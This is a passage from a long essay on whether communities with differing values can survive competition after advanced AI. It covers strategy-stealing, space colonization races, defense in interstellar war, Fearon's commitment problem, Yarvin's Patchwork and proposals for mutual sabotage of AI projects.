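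The loss is this small because the Eudaimonians put off nearly all their spending. Suppose instead that a community uses 5% of its growth for things it values, while a rival of the same size reinvests everything. When the rival has doubled *n* times, the community has doubled only 0.95*n* times, so it is behind by a factor of 2^(0.05*n*). The table gives that factor for different rates of spending.

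| Share of growth spent | After the rival's 10th doubling | After its 30th | After its 100th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1.07 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 20% | 4 | 64 | about 1 million |

Thirty doublings is roughly a billionfold increase, which Davidson thought a country might achieve by collecting all the sun's energy. A community that spent 5% of its growth along the way would end up with about a quarter of the combined total.

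The community could do much better by keeping its wants fixed. Suppose it sets aside 5% of its original capital, lives on the income from that and reinvests all the income from the rest. The other 95% grows as fast as the rival's capital, so the community never falls behind by more than a factor of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, even after a hundred doublings. This calculation fails if the community's population or wants grow with its wealth. Christiano makes a related point that people who care less than others about the distant future will have less influence over it, but he regards this as a one-time loss, and what they do invest can still keep pace.

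### Waiting a thousand years to spend

At 2% growth a year, thirty doublings take about 1,040 years. A religious town that followed the strategy strictly would have to ask about forty generations to live like its rival so that their descendants could pray in peace. That would be absorption by imitation, even if the town intended to stop eventually. Robin Hanson agreed with Shulman that a patient civilization could keep its share, but warned that it would need much foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

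The community's savings also have to be safe, especially once it begins to spend them. Suppose it and a power-maximizing rival have equal wealth. If the community turns half of its wealth into gardens and concert halls while the rival keeps everything available for war, the rival has twice as much to fight with. The community is then safe only if it can defend itself with half the resources its rival has for attack. Bostrom also worries about less violent ways of taking wealth, such as getting governments to pass laws that favor the stronger side. Even perfect property rights protect only what somebody already owns, so whoever grows fastest could still claim everything else.

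A community's values also have to last. Shulman points out that computers can compare copies and correct errors, which makes accidental changes to a machine's goals far rarer than mutations in animals. Bostrom accepts this for copying errors but thinks minds could still change as they learn, gain new abilities or combine with others. He suggests that a mind might authorize a trusted copy of itself to undo any change it would not have approved beforehand.

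Small changes would matter a lot over such a long time. If 5% of the wealth held by members who still meant to stop passed at every doubling to members who had come to like power for its own sake, those who still meant to stop would hold only about 21% of the community's wealth after thirty doublings. A community that spent 5% of its growth throughout would enjoy that spending and still have about 35% of the wealth it could have had.

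Finally, growth has to end. If it could go on forever, any community that stopped to enjoy its wealth would eventually become tiny next to one that didn't. Shulman thinks the expansion of the universe sets a limit, because it puts everything beyond the nearest few billion light-years out of reach. Once no new places remain to claim, communities gain nothing more by hurrying.

### Hiring someone else to compete

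In his July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether the strategy-stealing assumption is true. He begins by distinguishing labor, the values that direct it, and the things those values concern. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what the parents value. This arrangement can work even if the guard doesn't love the children and the children can't fight.

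Carlsmith is sure that human labor will not stay competitive after AGI, even if some people hope to keep human priests and poets. Human values might still be competitive if AI systems earned the money and fought the wars on people's behalf. He finds this idea alien and suspects that goals can't be separated so neatly from the minds that hold them, but he assumes it for the sake of argument to ask what problem would remain.

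If communities can delegate their economic work to machines, patience becomes much easier. Monks could pray all day while their machines reinvested nearly everything they earned, and a monastery with a fixed number of monks would fall behind very little. The monks would still need to own the machines and be able to trust them. Carlsmith sets aside the technical problem of getting an AI system to pursue its owner's intended goals, because he thinks that even a perfectly obedient machine could be at a disadvantage if its owner's values ruled out the most effective strategies.

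### Rivals who want the race

Carlsmith then distinguishes two kinds of competition that people often confuse. In one, every side would be better off if all of them stopped. Suppose two communities race for empty land worth 100. Each gets half but uses up 30 in the race, leaving it with 20. If they agree in advance to divide the land, each keeps 50. Both want the agreement, so the difficulty is making promises the other can believe. Carlsmith hopes better technology will help with that.

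In the other kind of race, at least one side values racing for its own sake. Carlsmith calls such values "locust-like", though he later regretted the name because it makes their holders sound like pests. These power-maximizers would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A community that wanted to use the galaxy, even for something as pointless as paperclips, would find that absurd and gladly agree to slow down. A community with locust-like values has no reason to agree, because it likes burning resources. Likewise, a rival that loves weapons has no reason to end an arms race. Refusing to join an ordinary race may encourage the other side to stop, but Carlsmith thinks that refusing to race against this kind of rival makes as little sense as cooperating with a leopard.

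This argument is strongest against a rival that enjoys consumption. A rival that wants to control as much as possible still dislikes waste, so in the example it would accept 60 of the 100 in return for calling off the race, and the other community would keep 40 instead of 20. But the rival would use the extra land to grow, so it would have more power in the next negotiation and could demand a larger share. After a series of such bargains, the other community could be left with very little, even though each bargain helped both sides.

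### Strategies a community won't copy

Carlsmith lists several other ways good values could be a handicap. The simplest is a moral constraint, such as a refusal to lie, steal or kill. The Moriori met a rival whose strategy was easy to understand, but they refused to copy it and kept Nunuku's Law.

Another possibility is that the most competitive way to organize a society involves suffering, exploitation or tyranny. People who find this unlikely often point out that free countries have done well. Carlsmith replies that about a century of evidence is a small sample of the ways people could arrange their politics. Qin's history supports him, since its harsh government helped it conquer six rivals.

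A community may also exist to protect something fragile, such as human beings, who need food, air and a narrow range of temperatures. A rival made up entirely of machines could do without most of these and threaten to take them away. Protecting values from change also requires sacrifices, as when Haredi families forgo ordinary schooling, and a rival that doesn't care what its successors want doesn't have to make them. It may also be easier to persuade people of some values than others, whatever their merits.

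Careful thought could be a disadvantage. A community that considers the consequences might reject a strategy because it causes great suffering, while a less reflective rival adopts it. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gives the example of a race to launch space probes, which would favor whoever spent the least time deciding what the probes should do. The commenter also raises vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that could destroy everything in its path. If someone with few resources could trigger it, others could not protect themselves by copying that person's strategy.

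The list may make good values look weaker than they are, because Carlsmith can pick a different rival for each item, which he admits is slightly unfair. A community with bad values might have scruples or fragile members of its own, and the process that produces rivals may never produce the worst one imaginable. He also doubts that competitors can be ranked on a single scale, since the winner can depend on the setting. A shark would beat a gorilla in the water but not on land.

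Valuing only power also doesn't make a community good at getting it. If others knew its aims, they would be afraid to ally with it and would have good reason to unite against it, as European states did against Napoleon. It could try to hide its aims, but then it would have to behave for long periods like a community that wanted something else. Communities with ordinary values lose this advantage if the power-seeking one grows strong enough to do without allies.

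### How much of value would be lost

One member of Carlsmith's audience suggested allowing every value system except the locusts'. This would be attractive for an archipelago, since nearly every charter could stay. Carlsmith agreed that it would help if only a narrow range of values turned out to have an unfair advantage, but said one would first have to check all the other ways of falling behind.

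It would also be hard to say which communities the ban covered. Two fast-growing towns might have the same laws and the same budget for decades, even if one grew because its people loved children and the other because its people loved growth. No full-blown locusts exist yet, as another listener pointed out, and the first ones would probably be only partly locust-like. Carlsmith expects steady pressure in that direction, because anyone who starts to enjoy money or power for its own sake may gain a small advantage over people who want it for something else. He notes that Nick Land, one of the people behind the "patchwork" version of the archipelago, thinks capitalism already creates this pressure.

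A world of power-maximizers might not be terrible, but Carlsmith thinks the chance that it would be very bad is high enough that nobody should simply let it happen. Its inhabitants would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would need to be highly intelligent and keep learning. If every mind sophisticated enough to model itself is conscious, which Carlsmith considers an open question, such a world would contain a great deal of consciousness. It might also be varied, with new strategies constantly replacing old ones as in an ecosystem, and he suggests that people might feel about it roughly as they feel about nature. He is less hopeful that it would contain pleasure and beauty, and he notes that cooperation for the sake of advantage doesn't extend to kindness toward the weak.

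This reply is more convincing for someone judging the universe as a whole than for a community that wants to keep its own laws. For example, it would not have helped the Moriori to learn that their conquerors were conscious and had interesting customs.

The commenter who raised vacuum decay puts the expected loss from leaving locusts completely unchecked at about 20% of the future's value. This figure rests on a guess that defense has about an 80% chance of having the advantage in space, in which case communities would keep most of what they reach first. Otherwise, nearly everything would be lost. On this estimate, each community faces roughly a one-in-five chance of losing nearly everything, rather than a certain loss of a fifth of its land. Because the same physics applies everywhere, all the communities would share the same outcome. The estimate leaves out what locusts would gain by arriving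 first if they were faster, and the commenter agrees that serious precautions would make sense while it is unknown whether defense has the advantage.

### Descendants nobody chose

Hanson expects competition to change our descendants' values a great deal, and he accepts this. He calls the present a "dreamtime", in which economies grow faster than populations and people can keep beliefs and habits that don't help them survive. If populations catch up, beliefs and habits will again have to help people survive in order to last. One reason to accept the change is that earlier generations would have disliked much of what people value now, yet few people today wish their ancestors had prevented it.

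Tight competition between communities would not necessarily eliminate odd customs, because some can be useful. The researcher Guive Assadi gives the example of Canadian caribou hunters who used oracle bones to decide where to hunt. The bones gave random answers, so the caribou could not learn which places to avoid. He discusses this in *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, and adds that nobody has counted what share of strange beliefs are useful in this way.

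*Will humanity choose its future?* (Assadi, 2025) focuses more on whether anyone will have chosen the future than on whether it will be good. It defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Its historical example is farming. On one common account, early farmers lived worse than hunter-gatherers, with more disease and, in time, slavery. But farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers had more children, outnumbered the hunter-gatherers and took over nearly everywhere. There is little evidence of how people felt, because no one at the time left a personal written account.

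Assadi cares about what people would have chosen beforehand. Those who live in the new world will probably approve of it, because competition tends to favor people who like the way things are. Minds that love working all day may be content, but that does not show that anyone before them would have wanted to create them. A future in which everyone says they are happy would therefore be consistent with both Hanson's acceptance of value change and Assadi's worry.

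Assadi argues that the world can avoid an evolutionary future only if it has a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or defenses so good that communities can ignore one another. The minimum risk is therefore the chance of having none of these. For illustration, suppose there is a 70% chance of having no world government, a 60% chance in that case of having no strong coordination, and a 50% chance, if both are missing, of having no strong defenses. The risk is then at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%. It could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition. These percentages are invented, and nobody has a good way to measure the real ones.

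### The price of prevention

Bostrom thinks it would be hopeless to rely on preventing power-maximizers from appearing. Some people alive today would make endless copies of themselves if they could, and others might come to want this later. Stopping all of them could require a society in which nobody may experiment or improve themselves. He would rather change the incentives, for instance through taxes that favor the kinds of mind people value. But this needs a singleton, and he acknowledges that a singleton could become a permanent, global, oppressive regime.

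Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion with more visible discomfort. He thinks the best futures would require much control over competition, at least where locust-like values are concerned. That might mean forbidding people to create agents with certain values, or limiting population growth, new technology, armies and settlement in space. He compares such control to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. An authority with that much control might be tyrannical or incompetent, and it might end harmless discovery and growth. It would also have to watch for locust-like values developing within itself.

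In Alexander's story, UniGov can wait until one community invades another, when everyone can see who broke the rules. But by the time a power-maximizing community invades, it may be stronger than UniGov's army. To be safe, UniGov would have to act earlier, against people who had hurt nobody, because of what it believed they wanted. It might mistake a community that simply liked large families for one that wanted power.

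## Competition for space and the defense of distant settlements

A community that feared both its neighbors and UniGov could try to move out of everyone's reach. The Moriori lived out of reach until other people learned to sail well enough to find them. In space, under known physics, even better ships couldn't exceed the speed of light. If invaders need millions of years to arrive and the defenders can see them coming, a settlement may be safe without a guarantor. But communities would first have to spread out, and the race to do so might change them.

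### What the frontier rewards

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out what kind of colonist would end up at the edge of an expanding civilization. In his model, a ship lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and builds a colony that later launches more ships. Whoever lands at an oasis first owns it from then on.

Suppose ships travel ten light-years between stars at half the speed of light, so each trip takes 20 years. One group of colonists grows for 30 years at each stop before launching more ships, and another grows for 20. The patient group advances ten light-years every 50 years and the hasty group ten every 40, so the hasty group crosses a thousand light-years a thousand years sooner. If a colony's resources double every five years, the patient group can launch four times as many ships, but the hasty group will already have settled the stars ahead.

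A colony can be too hasty, because it needs at least one ship to survive. Let *R*(*s*) be its resources after growing for *s* years, *C* the cost of a ship, and *A* the number of ships it must launch for one to arrive. Leaving out some smaller costs and delays, frontier colonists choose *s*, the distance *x* and the ship's speed *v* to make their average speed, *x* / (*s* + *x*/*v*), as high as possible while keeping

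*R*(*s*) / (*C* × *A*) ≥ 1.

At a stable frontier, exactly one ship from each colony survives on average. If two regularly survived, some colonists could leave earlier or fly farther, still replace themselves, and pull ahead of the others.

Most of what a frontier colony produces may therefore go into ships that never arrive. This makes tougher ships extremely valuable. If one ship in a trillion survives a trip, halving the risk per light-year raises that to one in a million, so colonists would be willing to give up a trillion plain ships for a million tougher ones.

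Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Colonists use up whatever supports rapid growth and ignore resources that take a long time to exploit. Even those left behind want to hurry after the frontier, so few stay to build anything lasting.

In this model, if a community stopped to enjoy its star, others would not conquer it but would claim everything beyond it. Slower colonists could live on what the first wave left behind. If they moved at 79% of the first wave's speed, they would reach about half as much volume.

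The result requires colonists with varied values who are free to act on them, which an archipelago provides by design. It also requires many generations of colonies, unchanging technology and no enforceable claims to empty stars. Hanson thinks such claims would be especially hard to enforce against ships traveling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Wei Dai suggested in an online discussion that regions might race only at their borders and leave their interiors alone. Hanson (1998) doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to model it. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate.

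Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, expects much less waste because he drops the assumption of many generations. His settlers can launch directly at distant galaxies, which leaves little time for selection, and can convert matter into energy perfectly. If they make a fraction *f* of their mass into probes and burn the rest for energy, the probes travel at √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light. Burning half the mass gives 87% of light speed. Burning 90% gives 99.5%, which is about 15% faster, but leaves a fifth as many probes.

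Dust and radiation eventually make higher speeds impractical. Sandberg calculates that one solar system's mass could send thousands of tonnes of probes toward every star in the reachable universe at about 96% of light speed. He concludes that rivals can race for space without using up much of what they claim, unless they have both reached the practical speed limit and keep adding probes to improve their chances of winning.

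### How to attack a galaxy

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) asks whether settlers could keep what they had claimed. He imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. Each side controls a whole galaxy, has nothing important left to invent, and prepares constantly for an attack. He says he is not a physicist and could be wrong about details.

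One weapon is a laser powered by Dyson spheres, structures that collect nearly all of a star's light. Millidge estimates that a whole galaxy could aim 10³⁵ watts at one target. Blowing the earth apart takes about 10³² joules, which the beam would deliver in about a millisecond (he says ten microseconds, but the error doesn't affect his argument). The victims would get no warning, since the beam travels as fast as any news of it. But attackers 2.5 million light-years away would see the target as it was 2.5 million years earlier, and their beam would take just as long to arrive. They could predict where a star would be by then, but not a habitat that had moved at random.

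Projectiles traveling close to the speed of light can search for targets as they approach and steer toward them, but the light from their launch arrives first. If a projectile were launched from 2.5 million light-years away at 90% of light speed, a defender who saw the launch would have nearly 280,000 years to prepare. The defender only needs to push the projectile off course with a laser. A sideways push of one meter per second, given a light-year away, makes it miss by 35,000 kilometers. The projectile can steer back, but it will run out of fuel before a laser powered by a star runs out of energy.

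Invasion ships have the hardest task because they must stop. They can't rely on the defender for fuel, so they have to carry their own. By Sandberg's formula, a ship arriving at 87% of light speed would need to start with 3.7 times the mass of its payload even if its engine turned matter perfectly into light. With the fusion engine he considers, it would need about 64,000 times. While the ship slows, its exhaust points at the defenders and would be visible for thousands of years. Braking with a magnetic sail would give off radiation too. Invaders who landed would face an established civilization with all its industry nearby, while their own supplies were millions of years away.

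To exploit these advantages, Millidge's defenders avoid planets and stars. They extract the hydrogen from their stars and spread it among billions of habitats, which use it as fuel and change course at random. This uses energy and slows thought, because messages take longer to travel within a mind spread across great distances. He concludes that a conquest would usually take more resources than it gained, so even a civilization with power-maximizing values would do better not to attack. He makes exceptions for attackers who hate their target and for victims too young to have prepared.

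### How wide the beam would be

Millidge's account of the laser contains a more serious error. He says that arrays thousands of kilometers across could hit a target a few hundred kilometers wide in another galaxy. But light spreads out after it leaves an opening. For an opening of width *D* and light of wavelength *λ*, the radius of the spot at distance *L* is

*r* = 1.22 × *λ* × *L* / *D*.

The table applies this to a wavelength of one micrometer and a distance of 2.5 million light-years. The last column shows how bright the spot would be if the array used the entire output of a star like the sun.

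| Width of the array | Radius of the spot | Brightness compared with sunlight on earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 190 times the earth–sun distance | One ten-thousandth |
| 1,000 km | 29 million km | About 110 times |
| 96 million km | 300 km | About a trillion times |

An array thousands of kilometers wide would light up a region millions of kilometers across. To focus its power on a target a few hundred kilometers wide, the array would have to be more than half as wide as the distance from the earth to the sun. That is possible for a civilization that builds around whole stars, but much harder than Millidge suggests. The array would also need few gaps, because gaps cause some of the power to miss the target.

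The correction mainly weakens the attacker, because the defender's lasers obey the same law but fire over much shorter distances. A one-kilometer laser aimed at a projectile one light-hour away makes a spot only 1.3 kilometers in radius. But the defender also loses some ability to retaliate, since a return shot has to cross the same 2.5 million light-years.

Even badly focused beams would endanger planets. If a whole galaxy fired Millidge's 10³⁵ watts through one-kilometer lasers aimed at the same place, the light would cover a region larger than the orbits of all the sun's planets and still be about 28,000 times as bright as sunlight.

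Moving protects a habitat better. If it changes speed by 100 meters per second in a direction the attacker doesn't know, after five million years it could be anywhere within 1.7 light-years of where the attacker expected. A whole galaxy's power spread over a circle that size would be less than a tenth as bright as sunlight. Millidge's conclusion therefore still holds despite the error for civilizations that can keep moving, but not for anyone living on a planet.

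### First settlement as lasting possession

If mature civilizations are this hard to dislodge, the first to settle a galaxy will probably keep it. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *War in space*, draws this conclusion from Millidge's essay. He expects a stable patchwork of galaxies and thinks a land grab lasting a few million years could determine almost permanently who owns what.

Sandberg gives another reason to expect claims to last. Defenders who can turn matter into energy could destroy their own resources rather than surrender them, so an invader would lose whatever it had spent on the war. This threat works only against invaders who want the resources, so it won't stop an enemy who wants the community gone.

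The same lasting possession that protects a community's galaxy can also shut other communities out. Sandberg finds that when two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can take everything. It sends the same probes to the same destinations and uses its extra resources to make them slightly faster. A group with 60% of the resources might therefore claim every galaxy rather than 60% of them. A country with an economic lead on Earth or in the solar system could turn it into permanent ownership of almost everything else.

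The weaker group could compete by launching secretly, or by gathering nearby resources before starting a long journey. In one of Sandberg's examples, the stronger group reaches a destination 200 light-years away in 240 years. The weaker one would need 361 years if it went directly, but only 214 if it first collected material from nearby space. Gathering resources first works only while the stronger group doesn't do the same.

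Waiting may also favor the stronger group. On a journey of a billion light-years, a ship that leaves a year later will arrive no later if the delay makes it faster by about one part in a billion. Both groups might therefore wait until their technology stops improving, when only their resources would differ. A small community that wanted a share would need an agreement before anyone left. Sandberg warns that nobody can enforce coordination over large distances, so bad rules at the start could lead to great waste later.

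### Settlement as a source of war

The philosopher Émile P. Torres, writing as Phil Torres, cites the same distances as a reason not to colonize space. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), Torres predicts that settlers on different worlds will become separate species, with bodies, languages and ideologies that others can't understand. Each may doubt that the others mean well, or even that they are conscious. Defensive preparations will then look like plans for attack, as in Jervis's security dilemma.

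On Earth a government can help people escape this dilemma, but Torres thinks space is too large for a government to do the same. A ship traveling at a quarter of light speed would take about 80 years to reach Gliese 581 d, a possible planet 20 light-years away, and its report would take another 20 to return. Police would arrive too late to be much use. Torres also doubts that threats of retaliation would keep the peace, because a victim among billions of species might not know whom to punish. Even a peaceful community might strike first because it feared what a neighbor would become. In the academic version of the argument, quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Torres concludes that the longer humanity delays colonization, the better.

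The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes a similar case in *Dark Skies* (2020), starting with settlement of the solar system. Settlers who can move asteroids for mining can also aim them at a planet, and he thinks such "planetoid bombs" could be millions of times as destructive as all nuclear weapons. According to Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*, he expects expansion to create an "extremely offense dominant" system. Deudney fears that the threat of war between settlements in this "solar archipelago" would push governments toward tyranny, including any world government on Earth. He would give up large-scale settlement for at least several centuries.

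The Space Review replies that asteroids are much less useful as weapons than nuclear bombs, and that Deudney never compares the dangers of settling space with those of staying on earth. An asteroid would usually take months or years to arrive, and telescopes could track it. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, takes the risks Deudney describes seriously but thinks people can reduce them. Distance is a weaker objection to government within the solar system than between stars. A radio message from earth reaches Neptune in about four hours, while news took days or weeks to cross the United States in 1787.

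Torres and Millidge disagree less than they seem to. Torres's examples are mostly planets 10 to 20 light-years away, and Millidge accepts that attack and defense are much more evenly matched between neighboring stars, though he still gives the defender a small advantage. Torres also mentions the idea that a suicidal cult might set off vacuum decay, which no amount of dispersal would protect against.

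### From orbit to other galaxies

The next table shows how the defender's advantages change with distance. The third column assumes that the target has changed its speed unpredictably by 100 meters per second, and ignores gravity.

| Distance | Age of the attacker's information when a beam hits | How far the target has strayed | Warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth to Mars, on average | 25 minutes | 150 km | 83 seconds |
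| Earth to the nearest star | 8.4 years | 27 million km | Under 6 months |
| Across the Milky Way | 200,000 years | 0.07 light-years | 11,000 years |
| The Milky Way to Andromeda | 5 million years | 1.7 light-years | 280,000 years |

An attacker as far away as the nearest star could use the output of a single star to cover the whole area where the habitat might be with light about 130 times as bright as sunlight. The maneuver that protected the habitat against an entire galaxy at Andromeda's distance would not work at this range, and the habitat would have to change speed by kilometers per second instead.

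These delays hardly exist in Earth orbit, where satellites follow predictable paths in plain view. Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argues that attackers have the advantage there because defenders can't hide, build fortifications or stay close to their supplies. He thinks the best defense is an immediate counterattack, but accepts that this may tempt states to strike first. The Space Force Journal warns that a nuclear explosion in low orbit could do enormous damage at little cost. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain*, however, argues that networks of thousands of satellites now favor defense, since an attacker has to destroy so many. Such networks hold up well against missiles that hit one satellite at a time, but less well against a nuclear explosion that damages many at once.

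Military beliefs about orbit may also be partly self-fulfilling. Townsend (2018), in *Space: An Offense-Dominant Environment?*, points out that armed forces that expect attack to win plan accordingly, then buy equipment that strengthens the expectation.

War between planets would probably resemble a siege. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* suggests that a full assault would be difficult because of the distance and the energy required, but that either side could bomb cargo ships, cut off supplies and jam radio signals. An early Mars colony would be too fragile to start a war and easy to coerce, since a blockade could kill the residents of a town that couldn't make its own air.

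Distance would therefore protect an archipelago inside one galaxy much less than it would protect the galaxy as a whole. Millidge expects short wars early in a galaxy's settlement, after which a single faction would own the galaxy. His defense against outsiders also requires a network that tracks any appreciable amount of mass or energy in the galaxy and immediately destroys hostile probes. Whoever ran that network could find and destroy any habitat, and the delays that protect the galaxy against an attack from Andromeda would be far shorter within the galaxy.

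## Who could guarantee the peace, and whether the guarantee would hold

Distance may protect one galaxy from another, but communities that live closer together need something else to restrain the strongest of them. The argument for a powerful guarantor is that a community outgrowing the rest can promise not to impose terms on them, but nobody can enforce the promise once that community is strong enough to break it. The others can foresee this, so they attack while they still can, rebuild themselves to match their rival, or submit on the best terms available. Any of these would end the archipelago. On this argument, the promise is credible only if a guarantor stronger than the strongest community can enforce it.

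### Why a rising community can't promise peace

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) explains why a promise to keep the peace can fail. War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so some peaceful division is nearly always better for both. Fearon finds two main reasons why rational leaders might still fight. They may hide what they know about their own strength, because bluffing can win better terms. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it.

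Suppose two communities share a valley that is worth 1 in each of ten periods. A war reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1, and the winner keeps the whole valley from then on. The rising community has a 0.4 chance of winning a war in the first period and a 0.8 chance in any later period.

If the declining community attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 = 5.9. If it waits, the most it can get in the first period is the whole valley, worth 1. After that, the rising community could expect 0.8 × 9 − 0.1 = 7.1 from a war and will accept nothing less, which leaves its neighbor at most 1.9. Peace is therefore worth no more than 2.9 to the declining community. (It is worth only 2.7 if the rising community dictates the terms, as in Fearon's own model.)

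| | Declining community | Rising community |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Peace without a guarantor | 2.9 at most | 7.1 at least |
| A 60–40 split that somebody enforces | 6 | 4 |

So the declining community attacks, although an enforceable 60–40 split would leave both sides better off than war. The rising community would gladly promise that split today, but its neighbor knows it would later gain by breaking the promise. Over the last nine periods, the rising community would get 3.6 if it kept its promise and at least 7.1 if it broke it.

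The two sides in this example agree about who is stronger, and both would like to avoid a war. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. He sees the same fear in Germany's leaders in 1914, who worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone could see that nobody could enforce such a promise once Russia was stronger.

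In the example, making war more harmful to both sides would secure peace only if the harm increased greatly. The loss war inflicts on each side would have to rise from 0.1 to 1.6 before peace, even on the best terms, was worth as much to the declining community as war. If the rising community dictated the terms, the loss would have to reach 5, half the value of everything at stake, because a more harmful war also makes the declining community's later threats to fight less believable.

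The speed of the change matters more. If the rising community's chance of winning climbed evenly from 0.4 to 0.8 over the ten periods, it could just keep the peace by sharing the valley. It would give its neighbor the whole valley in the first period, 0.91 of it in the second, and so on down to 0.1 in the last. These shares add up to 5.9, as much as the neighbor could expect from attacking at once. Neither side would need to trust the other, because the neighbor could still fight if the rising community stopped sharing. An intelligence explosion would shift power very rapidly, and Powell (2006) argues that a single mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, lies behind all the commitment problems that Fearon describes.

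A rising community could also give away some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which Fearon interprets as a way to avoid a preventive war. A community could share its AI chips or inventions in the same way, but a high birth rate would be much harder to share.

### Owners who want a profit

Curtis Yarvin thinks communities could keep the peace without a guarantor if they had the right owners. His *Patchwork* (2008), written under the pseudonym Mencius Moldbug, imagines a world of small realms, each owned by a company that has absolute power over it and runs it purely for profit. In the chapter on war, reprinted in Cave Complex's *Patchwork, A Reader*, Yarvin rejects any central authority. He argues that a body able to judge and punish the realms would itself be the government, and that one big state would mean the plan had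 failed.

Yarvin thinks each realm would leave the others alone because attacking them would lose money. Other realms would shun an attacker, its own residents might move out, and the victim would hit back. He thinks such threats will always deter sovereigns who care only about profit, and he expects these sovereigns to disarm gradually until their armies are no more than police forces.

His best argument is that conquest is seldom profitable. The history blog ACOUP's *Fireside Friday* (2023) supports him. Modern states usually ask whether invading a failed state would cost less than sending aid and handling refugees, rather than whether they could profit from conquering a neighbor. Even then, invasion has generally turned out to be the worse choice. Most countries therefore need very little military strength to deter an attack. The exception is a country whose neighbor has a grievance over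 lost land and might start a war that makes no financial sense.

Yarvin argues that the realms would stand together against irrational outsiders, forming temporary alliances if necessary. He admits that each realm might be tempted to leave the fighting to the others, but expects the damage to its reputation to outweigh the savings. He compares Patchwork partly to the Hanseatic League, which gives some reason for doubt, because the league's towns faced the same temptation and the league eventually broke up.

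The commitment problem is more serious because it arises between the calculating sovereigns that Yarvin wants. The declining community in the example attacks because attacking is worth 5.9 to it and waiting is worth 2.9. If it were a company, its shareholders would have good reason to fire a manager who waited.

One realm could also buy the others. Yarvin wants to prevent this by having each realm promise its residents that it will stay under independent ownership. He concedes that a realm could break this promise, though usually not at a profit. But residents can punish a realm only by moving to a competitor, so the promise gets weaker with every merger, and if one company owned the whole world, its residents would have no competitor to move to.

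The owners also have to control their soldiers. In the comments on Econlib's *Edward Stringham writes* (2009), a critic objected that a crowd might win the soldiers over, or that a general might seize the revenue. Yarvin replied that a "cryptographic command chain" would make weapons work only for the shareholders, so nobody would need the soldiers' loyalty. This might prevent a coup, but it would also stop soldiers from refusing to use their weapons on the residents.

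Rulers have little reason to adopt the parts of such a design that limit them. Scott Alexander complains in Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* that Yarvin now reassures people about autocracy by citing conditions under which it might go well, although the actual autocrats have met none of them. The Elysian objects to plans for replacing countries with small new states because those states would have to build powerful militaries or rely on the remaining countries that had them.

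### Threatening to sabotage the leader

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that rival states keep one another in check by sabotaging any state's aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI before it succeeds. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

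In the valley example, sabotage can prevent the shift in power without anyone having to make a promise or obey a central authority. If the declining community can keep wrecking whatever would raise its rival's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.8, the odds stay the same and a 60–40 split remains better than war for both. A rival that expects this also has less reason to fund the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would sit by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. States would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so the practical task is to make the threats more stable. This is a good answer to people who think such threats are too dangerous to discuss, but it doesn't show that they can be made stable.

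States would have to know when to sabotage a rival's AI project, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that they might not, because a rival's progress is hard to observe. They could notice a dangerous project too late to stop it, or panic and attack a harmless one. More rivals mean more false alarms. If fifty communities each had an independent 1% chance per year of wrongly deciding to sabotage a project, the project would be attacked at least once in about 40% of years.

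*The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong* claims that the threats don't produce a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that no side can improve on by changing only its own. It also warns that their uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely. Root (2026), in the RAND analysis *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds an equilibrium in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does.

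Root then adds the possibility that AGI leads to "wonder weapons", that the game repeats, and that either side might strike first. Each addition makes the competition worse. This is surprising for repetition, which often helps people cooperate because they can punish a cheat in the next round. Fearon explains why it may not help here. He imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The one who is shot can't punish the betrayal later.

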